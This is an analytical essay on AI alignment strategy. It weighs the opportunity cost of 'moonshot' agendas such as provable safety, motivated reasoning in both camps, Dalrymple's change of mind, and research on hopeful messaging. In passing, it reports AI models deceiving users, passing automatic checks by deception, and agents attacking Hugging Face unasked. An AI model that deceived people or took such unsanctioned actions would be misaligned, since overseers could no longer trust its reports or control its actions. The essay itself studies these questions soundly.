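A moonshot with a 2 per cent chance of success adds 1.4 points and is worthwhile in every row. If too little time would make both it and mainstream work fail, it adds only 0.8 points and is barely worthwhile in the last row. How easily researchers could move to mainstream work matters most for the moonshots least likely to succeed. A programme with a 0.3 per cent chance adds 0.2 points, which makes it worthwhile if it employs outsiders but not if it employs the field's best supervisors.

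Money is easier to redirect than people. If a funder could use a moonshot's budget to hire 50 other people for mainstream work, the loss returns to 0.5 points whatever the moonshot's staff would have done. The interviews suggest that 50 capable applicants exist but that there are too few people to supervise them. Funders also can't always redirect money. ARIA's programme has almost four times the budget of the £15 million alignment fund that the minister cited in the Lords. A critic of provable safety would probably call that a poor allocation. But ARIA supports risky research in many fields, so if it hadn't backed this programme, the money might have gone to something unrelated to AI.

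Grant-makers' attention is harder to measure. The agendas counted here as moonshots, together with agent foundations, make up 13 of the roughly 70 in Arb Research's review, but have perhaps a twentieth of the people. A funder whose staff spent equal time on each agenda would therefore spend nearly a fifth of that time on these 13. An unusual proposal may also take longer to judge, because fewer experts can assess it.

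People who put policy first would compare moonshots with campaigning instead. The 2025 forum count lists only 79 FTEs at organisations it classes as advocacy, including ControlAI and PauseAI. If ten moonshot researchers became campaigners, that group would grow by about an eighth. Few mathematicians would be good at briefing politicians, but people who found and lead moonshots often are, since they have already persuaded funders to back an unlikely plan. The count also includes one moonshot that wound down, at MIRI, which it lists with 10 technical staff until 2024 and five advocacy staff afterwards. It doesn't show where the others went.

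### When AI agents do the research

All these estimates assume that people are the scarce input. That may not last, because AI agents now write much of the code and run many of the experiments in AI research. Arb Research reports that leaders at three large AI companies expect AI research to be fully automated at dates ranging from mid-2027 to 2035. If agents take over newcomers' work, organisations will need fewer newcomers, but someone will still have to choose the questions and judge whether the results mean what they seem to.

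That would make senior researchers still more valuable. Suppose each of the five senior people in the table could direct agents doing the work of 20 researchers instead of supervising four newcomers. Mainstream work would then lose the equivalent of 114 researchers, or 1.14 points, and the moonshot would need a 1.6 per cent chance of success to break even. This overstates the loss, because that much extra mainstream work would have diminishing returns. The same people could also direct agents on the moonshot, which would improve its odds.

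Provable safety may need less of researchers' time than other agendas, because computers can check the proofs that agents write. But the specifications and the model of the world still need the kind of human judgment that is in short supply.

As agents take over more of the work, computing power becomes a larger part of the cost, and a data centre that produces proofs one day can run safety tests just as well the next. Agents may also make it easier for people to switch, since a mathematician who can delegate the programming might become useful in mainstream work much sooner. Both changes would push the opportunity cost of provable safety back towards the full 0.5 points. So far, though, safety teams have had to compete for chips more with products than with one another, as OpenAI's Superalignment team found.

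Brain emulation would change less because, although agents can help trace neurons, technicians still have to prepare and scan the tissue. Most of those technicians would have no role in mainstream alignment work if the project closed.

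## How each side explains the other's motives

Estimates of what researchers would otherwise be doing leave out why they chose their current work. Each camp tends to explain the other's choices rather than its own. Mainstream researchers say moonshot researchers choose problems for their beauty, and moonshot researchers say mainstream researchers choose theirs for the pay. Neither explanation is evidence about whether anybody's plan will work, but both give people a reason not to listen to the other side.

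### Two diagnoses

Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI makes both accusations in a comment beneath Dalrymple and Alfour's *Dialogue* (2026), a written debate about whether AI has grasped what is good. Listing ways people lose their judgment without noticing, he writes that some "waste their whole careers on what's elegant instead of what's useful", while thousands of effective altruists "get tricked into supporting AI companies in the name of safety". He thinks people lose their judgment by default unless they take precautions.

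| | Said of moonshot researchers | Said of mainstream researchers |
|---|---|---|
| What draws them | Elegant problems | Quick results they can measure |
| What rewards them | Being among the few who see | Salary, status and closeness to power |
| What they avoid | Politics and a frightening near future | A quarrel with employers and friends |

Alfour told Dalrymple that he had long seemed "much too biased for Big Thoughts". Dalrymple had said that people like him, who had spent more than 1,000 hours talking with language models, could get a good sense of a new one in about two hours. When he then predicted that a sudden change in the models' moral understanding had already happened, Alfour replied drily that there had been many such changes "for those with the eyes to see".

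The accusation that moonshot researchers are escaping politics is less well supported. The charge of "avoidance" made by the head of CeSIA applies at least as well to mainstream work, and Tegmark, who works on proofs, also campaigns for a ban.

On the other side, Ngo suspects in *What just happened?* that some people want to pull a lever that feels important, some fear failing to fulfil their potential, and some are attracted by "money and prestige and proximity to power". He includes himself, recalling that years ago he voted down a post by Adam Shimi about the field's reluctance to criticise AI companies, apparently because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. When he found the vote again, he was horrified at "how sycophantic my past self was". Yet he believes that alignment researchers think about their effect on the world more earnestly than any other group of their size.

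One forum essay compares interpretability researchers to the scientists of the Apollo programme, who could see themselves as explorers while developing rocketry also useful for missiles. Its author argues that companies have commercial reasons to steer idealists towards safety work that also improves products, and that training programmes prepare people for jobs whose pay and prestige are a poor guide to their value.

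Nobody has surveyed either group to see how common these motives are. Ngo's story about his vote covers only a single incident, but it is better evidence than most of the rest because he is describing his own thinking and had no reason to flatter himself.

### What psychologists have found

The standard account of motivated reasoning comes from a 1990 review by the psychologist Ziva Kunda. She argued that people who want to believe something try to build a case for it that would persuade an impartial observer, and that they believe it only if they can find enough support. Their motive affects which memories they search and how hard they look for flaws.

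In one of her experiments, men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, while men's views didn't depend on how much they consumed. The gap among women appeared only when the article described the danger as serious.

Peter Ditto and colleagues pooled 51 experiments on political bias and found that people judged the same information more favourably when it suited their politics, with liberals and conservatives doing so to about the same degree. There is much less support for the popular idea that unwelcome evidence makes people hold their views more strongly. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock gave Americans evidence on subjects such as gun control and the minimum wage, and found that people's views generally moved slightly toward the evidence, whatever they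 had believed before.

It is also hard to show that a motive is responsible for someone's view. A person who doubts a study because it contradicts everything else she knows may be reasoning sensibly. A mathematician who has seen many systems pass their tests and then fail has reason to distrust tests, whether or not she enjoys proofs.

If Kunda is right, motives influence people's beliefs most when the evidence supports several conclusions. Evidence about how to control an AI that doesn't exist yet is very ambiguous, so both camps can easily believe what suits them. Kunda also reported that people reason more carefully when they expect to justify their judgments to others.

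### Bulverism

Anyone using this psychology can make the mistake C. S. Lewis called "Bulverism". SuperSummary's guide to his essay collection *God in the Dock* defines it as assuming that an opponent is wrong and attacking his motives instead of his argument. Lewis named it after an imaginary boy, Ezekiel Bulver, who hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Bulver's mother replies that her husband only says so because he is a man.

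Lewis's other example is a man who believes he has a large bank balance. Studying his psychology will never show whether this is wishful thinking, because the only way to find out is to check his arithmetic. If the arithmetic is wrong, it then makes sense to ask why he got it wrong.

In the alignment dispute, anyone with the training can check whether a proof is valid or whether a benchmark measures capability, whatever the motives of the person who produced it. But nobody can yet check whether a plan would control a superintelligence, so funders have to rely partly on what experts say, and the experts' motives matter.

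Suppose a funder thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a plan is sound. A disinterested expert would endorse 90 per cent of sound plans and 30 per cent of unsound ones, so her endorsement triples the odds and raises the chance to 25 per cent. An enthusiast would endorse 99 per cent of sound plans and 80 per cent of unsound ones, so his endorsement raises the chance only to about 12 per cent. Nine more enthusiasts with the same motive would add little, because they would mostly endorse the same plans. A funder who treated all ten endorsements as independent would wrongly put the chance at 48 per cent.

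An enthusiast's rejection of a plan is stronger evidence than the expert's, because he so rarely rejects anything. It lowers the chance to about 0.6 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent after the expert's rejection. For the same reason, MIRI's verdict on its own programme carries weight. So do warnings from company researchers that the hard part is still to come, although a safety team has an interest in the problem remaining unsolved.

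### Dalrymple's change of mind

Dalrymple's move away from provable safety was unusually public. In January 2026 he put the risk of doom at 5 to 8 per cent, which was lower than his earlier estimate but still, he said, unacceptable. By July, when The Cognitive Revolution released its interview with him, he had lowered it to less than 5 per cent.

He told The Cognitive Revolution that he read a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil at age eight and concluded that very intelligent machines would also be very wise. He dropped this belief because of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without seeing any human games and became stronger than the version that had studied them. He reasoned that a machine that could become so capable without learning anything from people might be dangerous without being wise. At Oxford he tried to work out how to train a machine to be wise, got stuck, and turned to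 containing AI with formal proofs.

He has now largely returned to his original view. He believes that goodness is a "natural abstraction", a concept that fits the world so well that different minds would arrive at it independently. Language models learn almost every human concept from text before anyone trains them to pursue goals, and he thinks that making those concepts coherent leads them to understand what is good. He thinks this happened somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

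Part of his evidence comes from experiments on emergent misalignment, in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code and found that it also began to praise Hitler. He infers that models represent good and evil as opposite ends of one scale, so training a model in any virtue should strengthen the others. Training it only to pass automatic checks has the opposite effect, because a model can pass by deceiving. He thinks this is why OpenAI's o3 became what he calls a "pathological liar". He expects companies to correct such mistakes because a dishonest product doesn't sell.

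But most of his confidence comes from talking to the models. He has questioned each new one since GPT-2 to see whether it was becoming wise, and in 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 began to seem wise to him. In a second written dialogue, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism* (Vals and davidad, 2026), he calls this evidence "non-transferable".

His views on policy have changed too. He argued for international governance at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, and thinks a pause would have been better then. He says open models are now close to dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and China is working to make its own advanced chips. He therefore expects both good and rogue AI to spread, and wants good AI as soon as possible to build defences, for example by rewriting critical software with formal proofs.

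### The debate with Alfour

Alfour replied that neither people nor machines have found a natural abstraction of good, and that people's moral judgment works close to everyday experience but fails badly beyond it. If somebody had found one, he would expect results such as widely accepted answers on abortion and euthanasia, or democracies that reliably solve coordination problems. He added that the models regularly lied to him. Dalrymple agreed that they do. He compared them to a student who understands calculus but still makes mistakes in an exam, and blamed the way companies train models to write code.

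Dalrymple then said that talking to language models about the question had restored his confidence over the past year. Alfour found this embarrassing to answer. He wrote that publicly psychoanalysing someone who had answered his questions nicely for 45 minutes "may be a bit much", so they agreed to discuss the general problem.

Alfour argued that the brain adapts to whatever it spends time with, even in clever or detached people, so someone who talks to an unreliable source for hundreds of hours gradually picks up its associations and tastes and starts to imagine how it would react. Dalrymple accepted much of this. He said he would have stayed away from language models if keeping his own judgment sound had been his first priority, but he thought understanding them mattered more. In late 2024 he had stopped using them for a week and consulted people before deciding whether to continue. He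 also recommends that some people never talk to the models, in case everyone who does is compromised.

As a remedy, Dalrymple advised users to insist on honesty and learn to spot increasingly subtle deceptions. Alfour called this advice harmful because a user who no longer notices any deception may have reached the limit of what they can detect. Dalrymple answered that he still notices subtle deceptions every day.

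One participant in an online discussion said that either the models had fooled Dalrymple, who understood the danger better than almost anyone, or he was right and alignment researchers were no longer needed. Others thought he might just be overconfident, or might have grown fond of the models. One compared this to economists who understand markets better than most people but play down the faults of markets. A reader of the second dialogue called Dalrymple's theory of ethics a "promissory note", because he hadn't worked out its central concept.

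The evidence from conversation is also weak because a model that had grasped what is good would talk in much the same way as one that had learned which answers thoughtful people find wise. More hours of conversation would therefore do little to show which one he was talking to.

### The same facts in every story

A critic of moonshots can say that Dalrymple has swapped one grand idea for another. He once planned a formal model of the world and now grounds ethics in a coalition of minds spread across possible universes. He says he holds his wider philosophical views because they make old puzzles, such as why anything exists, stop being vexing. A critic of mainstream work can reply that Dalrymple was won over by AI companies' products after spending an enormous amount of time with them.

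Admirers of the best-known advocate of proofs disagree about why he gave up his original plan. Defenders of mainstream work say he examined the evidence and found that ordinary training was working. Defenders of provable safety say he never conceded that the proofs had failed. He still thinks engineers could contain a superintelligence for 20 or 30 years, and he gave up the plan because he no longer expected governments to cooperate.

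If he had not changed his mind, the critic of moonshots would have said he was too attached to proofs to notice how well the models behaved. When an explanation fits either outcome, the one that happened is not evidence for it.

About fourteen years ago he wrote online that he was not worried about AI risk, for reasons much like his present ones. He later retracted the comments and is now tempted to reinstate them. His return to a view he held from childhood makes an emotional explanation somewhat more likely. But he also judged Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 to be "steps in the wrong direction", and someone who only wanted reassurance would have had little reason to criticize newer models.

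### Tests that treat both sides alike

One test is to ask people in advance what would change their minds. Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that a shutdown was still conceivable after a "big warning shot" other than misuse, which would lead people to say they had been wrong to relax. The interview appeared on 12 July 2026, days before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Nobody had asked the agents to do it, so the attack looks like the kind of event he meant. But he had also predicted rogue AI, so he could treat the attack as expected. His condition would have been more useful if he had said how large the event had to be.

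That summer's events moved someone else in the opposite direction. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is by someone who works for an AI safety organisation and had scoffed at the idea that an AI might decide to escape during a laboratory evaluation. The writer had put the risk of doom at 5 to 15 per cent, but admits this came from "emotional vibes". Dalrymple's figure was similar and had far more theory behind it, but neither had tied their number to anything that could prove it wrong.

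Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) apply this test to the pessimists in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complaining that Yudkowsky and Soares's book predicting human extinction offers little evidence for its claim. All three have an obvious interest in making this complaint, because they are defending their own company against critics who say its work will destroy the world. That doesn't make the complaint wrong, but it is fair to ask what they would have to see before they stopped that work. A laboratory could likewise state what share of deliberately planted faults its tests can miss before it stops relying on them, and a moonshot could name a system it will have verified by a certain date.

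Dated predictions are a second test. When Dalrymple proposed his original plan in 2022, he said it would take five to ten years, while Connor Leahy, Alfour's co-author, expected 30 to 60. Some useful tools are due by the end of 2027, but the whole plan needed far more than tools, so neither forecast has yet proved right. Dalrymple also predicts that confusion about the classic moral dilemmas will largely dissolve by 2032. To test this, he and Alfour could agree now on ten dilemmas and a panel of people, record the panel's answers, and ask again in 2032. They would also have to rule out agreement that came only from everyone talking to the same chatbots, which Alfour has said he wouldn't count.

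A third test is what people give up for their beliefs. Dalrymple no longer directs ARIA's programme, although he still advises it. Garriga-Alonso gave up his job in AI safety because he was optimistic about alignment. A researcher who joins an AI company because she thinks its safety work is valuable may be equally sincere, but the job also pays well, so her choice is weaker evidence of what she believes.

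The sacrifice has to matter to the person. Someone who resigns from a laboratory loses a salary but may gain admirers among campaigners, and a theorist on modest pay may care more about the respect of a few colleagues than about money. Even a large sacrifice shows only that someone is sincere. In the earlier example, if the enthusiast had lost his job for endorsing the plan, a funder could reasonably treat his endorsement more like the disinterested expert's. That would put the chance that the plan is sound nearer 25 per cent than 12, so it would still probably be unsound.

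## Hope, morale and stated odds

A researcher can sincerely overrate a plan, because a little extra confidence makes it easier to spend years on work that will probably fail. If nobody could work hard on a long shot without overrating it, every moonshot would give false reassurance, first of all to its own staff. Alignment researchers have argued about this since 2022, mostly through two slogans.

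### Dignity and outs

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post whose title said that MIRI had adopted a "Death with Dignity" strategy. The title was a joke, but most of the post was serious. He thought humanity would almost certainly fail to align AI, and that people would struggle to stay motivated when doubling a tiny chance of survival still leaves a tiny chance. He suggested working for dignity instead of survival, with dignity measured by the logarithm of the odds of survival, so that a project earns one point whenever it doubles the odds. Raising the odds from 1:1,000 to 2:1,000 earns the same point as raising them from 1:4 to 1:2, although the first adds about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of survival and the second adds about 13.

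Dignity points, which measure the log odds of survival, may encourage people, but they are a poor rule for choosing between plans. One critic compared a flat 0.5 per cent chance of survival with a gamble equally likely to produce a 0.1 per cent or a 1 per cent chance. The gamble is better because its chances average 0.55 per cent. But its average log odds correspond to only about 0.32 per cent, so someone maximising dignity points would turn it down.

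In the post, Yudkowsky also told readers not to make comforting assumptions. The inventor of a clever scheme might reason that everyone will die if it fails, so she may as well act as if it will work. Yudkowsky called this an escape from unpleasant thoughts. He said such schemes usually do harm, because their inventors brush objections aside and draw resources away from more realistic efforts. He expected that if humanity survived, it would be because something turned out easier than anyone had thought, and people who had kept an accurate picture of the situation were ready to take advantage of it.

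That is close to the critics' charge against moonshots, and it comes from a man who had spent years on one. But he did not regret MIRI's attempt, because nobody could have known the problem was too hard until somebody tried. He accepted working on something unlikely to succeed but objected to pretending about the odds.

Jeffrey Ladish, another writer on AI risk, agreed with the strategy but found the slogan depressing because it made him picture a terminally ill patient. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), he used a card players' phrase, also used by Ngo, that means planning around the few draws that could still win a losing game. Ladish warned readers not to assume that a particular scheme would succeed. He knew of no outs himself, so he took the advice mostly to mean looking for them, for example by searching for new alignment strategies or policies that would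 buy time.

Commenters pointed out that a card player knows what is in the deck, but nobody knows all the ways AI could go well. One expected a hundred people playing to their own outs to work at cross-purposes. Another feared that a few would talk themselves into dangerous plans by assuming there was no other way to win. Ladish thought this concern was legitimate but worried more that too few people were trying to come up with good plans.

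### Five even chances

Ladish's advice can turn into the habit that Yudkowsky warned against if people make one unlikely assumption after another. Suppose that a plan for provable safety works only if AI companies slow down, engineers can build an accurate enough model of the world, AI agents can write the proofs, regulators insist on them, and nobody steals an unguarded copy of the AI. If each of these has an even chance and they are independent, the plan's chance is

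0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.03125

or about 3 per cent.

The team might make these assumptions one at a time over several years. Each would seem fair, because the plan can't work without it. By the fifth, people might be thinking only about whether that one will hold. If asked for the plan's odds, they would say about 50 per cent, which is 16 times the true figure of about 3 per cent. They would also turn down better projects, such as one with a 5 per cent chance that needs none of the five assumptions, because 5 per cent looks poor beside 50.

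Yudkowsky thought that a person could reasonably bet on a comfortable improbability only once in a lifetime, and that people who make such bets usually don't keep count. Ladish tried to separate these improbabilities from things that have to go right in any successful plan. For example, someone who designs inspections for a treaty is working on one necessary part without assuming that governments will sign it. She can believe that the other parts will probably fail.

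A plan with a 3 per cent chance of success can still deserve a lot of effort. In the earlier example, assigning 50 researchers to such a plan would add about 2.2 percentage points to the chance of safety, compared with 0.5 for mainstream work. But, as in the first example of a pause, the plan gives a minister almost no reason to relax.

Multiplying can also make a plan look worse than it is, because assumptions often hold or fail together. Suppose there is an even chance that governments cooperate, and that each of the five assumptions has an 80 per cent chance if they do and a 20 per cent chance if they don't. Each still has a 50 per cent chance overall, but the chance that all five hold is

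0.5 × 0.8⁵ + 0.5 × 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.16.

A pessimist who multiplied five halves would understate this plan's chances fivefold. Even so, it would fail about five times out of six.

### Hope without belief

In a 2004 essay, Philip Pettit compared hope with precaution, arguing that both can guide what people do without changing what they believe. A cautious builder budgets for higher costs than she expects. A hopeful person similarly acts as if the outcome she wants had a good chance. This keeps her from losing heart at each piece of bad news, and her estimate of that chance need not change.

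On Pettit's account, the hopeful person acts on one probability while believing another, which leaves her open to the mistake in the example. The builder's precaution costs her only a little money if she is wrong. But a research team that acts for years as if its plan had an even chance may forget that it once estimated lower odds, and its budgets, schedules and public statements will all reflect the higher figure.

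In *How We Hope* (2013), Adrienne Martin imagines two cancer patients who join a trial of an experimental drug. Both badly want to be cured and know that the chance is tiny, but one hopes for a cure much more than the other. Their beliefs about the odds can't explain the difference. Martin argues that the hopeful patient treats the small chance as good enough to justify planning around a cure, imagining it and taking comfort from it. The patient's goals and needs bear on whether the chance is good enough for those purposes, but evidence settles what the chance is.

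On this view, a mathematician can build her career around a proof that she thinks has a 3 per cent chance of success. How she prepares for the chance that it fails will show whether hope has influenced her beliefs. A patient who hopes for a cure can still write a will, and a researcher who hopes for a proof can still campaign for a pause, as Tegmark does.

### Despair and burnout

Keeping the odds in mind can be hard on people. Yudkowsky wrote in his post that he had worked hardest when survival seemed about as likely as not, had partly burned himself out, and was now trying a little less hard. One reader said the post had brought them to tears and asked for guidance on mental health. Ladish had spoken to a leading alignment researcher who was less motivated because Yudkowsky had said so often that every plan would fail.

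But another reader decided to start working on alignment because of the post, after realising that the experts had no plan. Others disliked the slogan and said they would keep fighting whatever the odds. One was weighing AI safety against a well-paid job they enjoyed and leaned towards AI safety, but expected to go into art if the chance of success turned out to be literally zero.

Newcomers may suffer for other reasons. A commenter on *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* described repeatedly telling stressed beginners that they didn't need to master decision theory or advanced logic to do alignment research. The commenter also wondered how much of the gloom among MIRI's leaders came from depression. In remarks quoted beneath MIRI's 2024 announcement, Nate Soares said he was discouraged because nobody seemed to be working on the hard parts of the problem, and that its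 difficulty alone wasn't enough to undermine his hope. Some of his colleagues were much more optimistic.

These recollections come from people who chose to post, and nobody seems to have counted how many researchers leave the field in despair. Garriga-Alonso left because he was optimistic. Still, the anecdotes suggest that the same low odds discourage some people and motivate others, so a director can't assume that being honest about the odds will drive her team away.

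### The odds a minister hears

How likely a plan is to succeed and how hard to work on it are separate questions. Cold Takes' *The Bayesian Mindset* describes the usual way of combining them, which is to choose the action with the highest expected value. A researcher can therefore devote her life to a plan with a 3 per cent chance of success if success would be valuable enough and she has no better option. A minister deciding whether to wait for that plan needs to know its odds, and he can infer very little about them from her devotion.

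Suppose a director thinks her project has a 3 per cent chance of success but tells her team it has 30, and their enthusiasm raises the true chance to 4. By the earlier arithmetic, the extra point adds 0.7 points to the chance of safety. But if the ministry also hears the 30 per cent figure, and this lowers the chance of a policy that would add 20 points to safety by 3.5 points, the gain disappears. She would do better to encourage people in a way that doesn't depend on the number.

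Yudkowsky rejected the argument for exaggerating hope to win resources. He wrote that if good people lie, their words stop carrying information and they can no longer coordinate, even with each other. MIRI likewise treats candour as a good default in its communications. Candour is easier for MIRI because low odds of success support its case for halting AI development, whereas a director who needs a grant has a reason to overstate them.

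She can also mislead without lying. "Fifty per cent if governments cooperate" may be an honest estimate, but an adviser shortening the briefing note will probably cut the condition. It would be safer to give the overall figure first and then list the assumptions behind it.

### Experiments on hopeful messages

Climate researchers have long disagreed about whether to stress danger or hope. Troy (2025), in *Can you picture it*, describes the worries that frightening messages leave people feeling helpless and that comforting ones make them complacent. Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, tested the second worry. In their main experiment, 431 people read an optimistic, a pessimistic or a neutral message about progress in reducing global carbon emissions, whose growth had stalled in 2014. Compared with the pessimistic message, the optimistic one made people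 feel less at risk, less distressed and less motivated to help cut emissions. It didn't strengthen their sense that action could work, although advocates of hopeful messages had predicted it would.

This result shows that the optimistic message motivated people less than the pessimistic one did. It doesn't show that optimism lowered motivation from its starting level. The optimistic message also reported progress that had already happened, whereas a moonshot offers only a possibility, so the experiment more closely matches announcements about mainstream alignment work.

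Meijers and Rutjens studied faith in future science directly in four experiments, reported in *Affirming belief in scientific progress reduces environmentally friendly behaviour* (2014). Rutjens's *Start making sense* (2012) contains an earlier version with detailed figures. Participants read one of two invented newspaper articles. One described science as rapidly solving problems such as cancer and climate change, and the other said that progress was real but too slow.

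In the third experiment, 41 students rated their environmental attitudes on a seven-point scale. Those who read the confident article averaged 5.15, and those who read the doubtful one averaged 5.95. In the fourth, 84 people imagined running a polluting factory and chose how often to use its costly filters. Those who read the confident article chose 70 per cent of the time on average, and those who read the doubtful one chose 83 per cent. The gap closed when people first recalled an event they had fully controlled. Meijers and Rutjens infer that people want the world to seem orderly, and that those who trust science to keep it orderly feel less need to act themselves.

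If that is right, it could apply to a minister who hears that mathematicians will soon be able to prove AI safe. But the evidence is weak. The study had no neutral article for comparison, so the doubtful article may have increased people's efforts without the confident one reducing them. The gap among the 41 students was about one standard deviation, while the largest shifts in belief in the American survey of 2,509 people about aerosols were about a fifth of that. With about 20 people in each group, a difference smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations would have failed the usual test of significance, so significant results from a study that size are always large.

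No direct replication of the four experiments seems to have appeared, and related work gives some reason for caution. FORRT's replication catalogue entry *Past-focused environmental comparisons promote proenvironmental outcomes for conservatives* records one attempt to repeat that study of environmental messages, which failed. *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021) reports that psychologists also disagree about whether stressing consequences or solutions does more to persuade people that climate change is real.

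People may disagree partly because they hope for different things. A 2019 paper drew on two national surveys of Americans, the second covering 1,310 people, none of them certain that global warming was a myth. The researchers sorted hopes and doubts by whether those beliefs left room for human action, then compared them with support for climate policies.

| Attitude | Typical statement | Correlation with support for climate policy |
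|---|---|---|
| Constructive hope | Humanity will rise to the occasion | 0.22 |
| Constructive doubt | Most people are unwilling to act | 0.20 |
| False hope | Nature, or science and technology, will solve it | −0.44 |
| Fatalistic doubt | It is already too late | −0.40 |

People who had both constructive hope and constructive doubt were especially willing to take political action such as writing to officials. Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) uses these findings to argue that some pessimists respond well to warnings. A researcher who thinks her plan could work but will probably fail fits both constructive attitudes. A minister who expects research of any kind to remove the need for a law is closer to false hope.

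The surveys can't show that these attitudes caused people's views on policy. People who think nature will take care of global warming may oppose the policies because they doubt that humans cause it. Like the geoengineering experiments, all these studies were of ordinary people, although governments and corporations have the main responsibility for acting, according to a British Psychological Society article on climate appeals.
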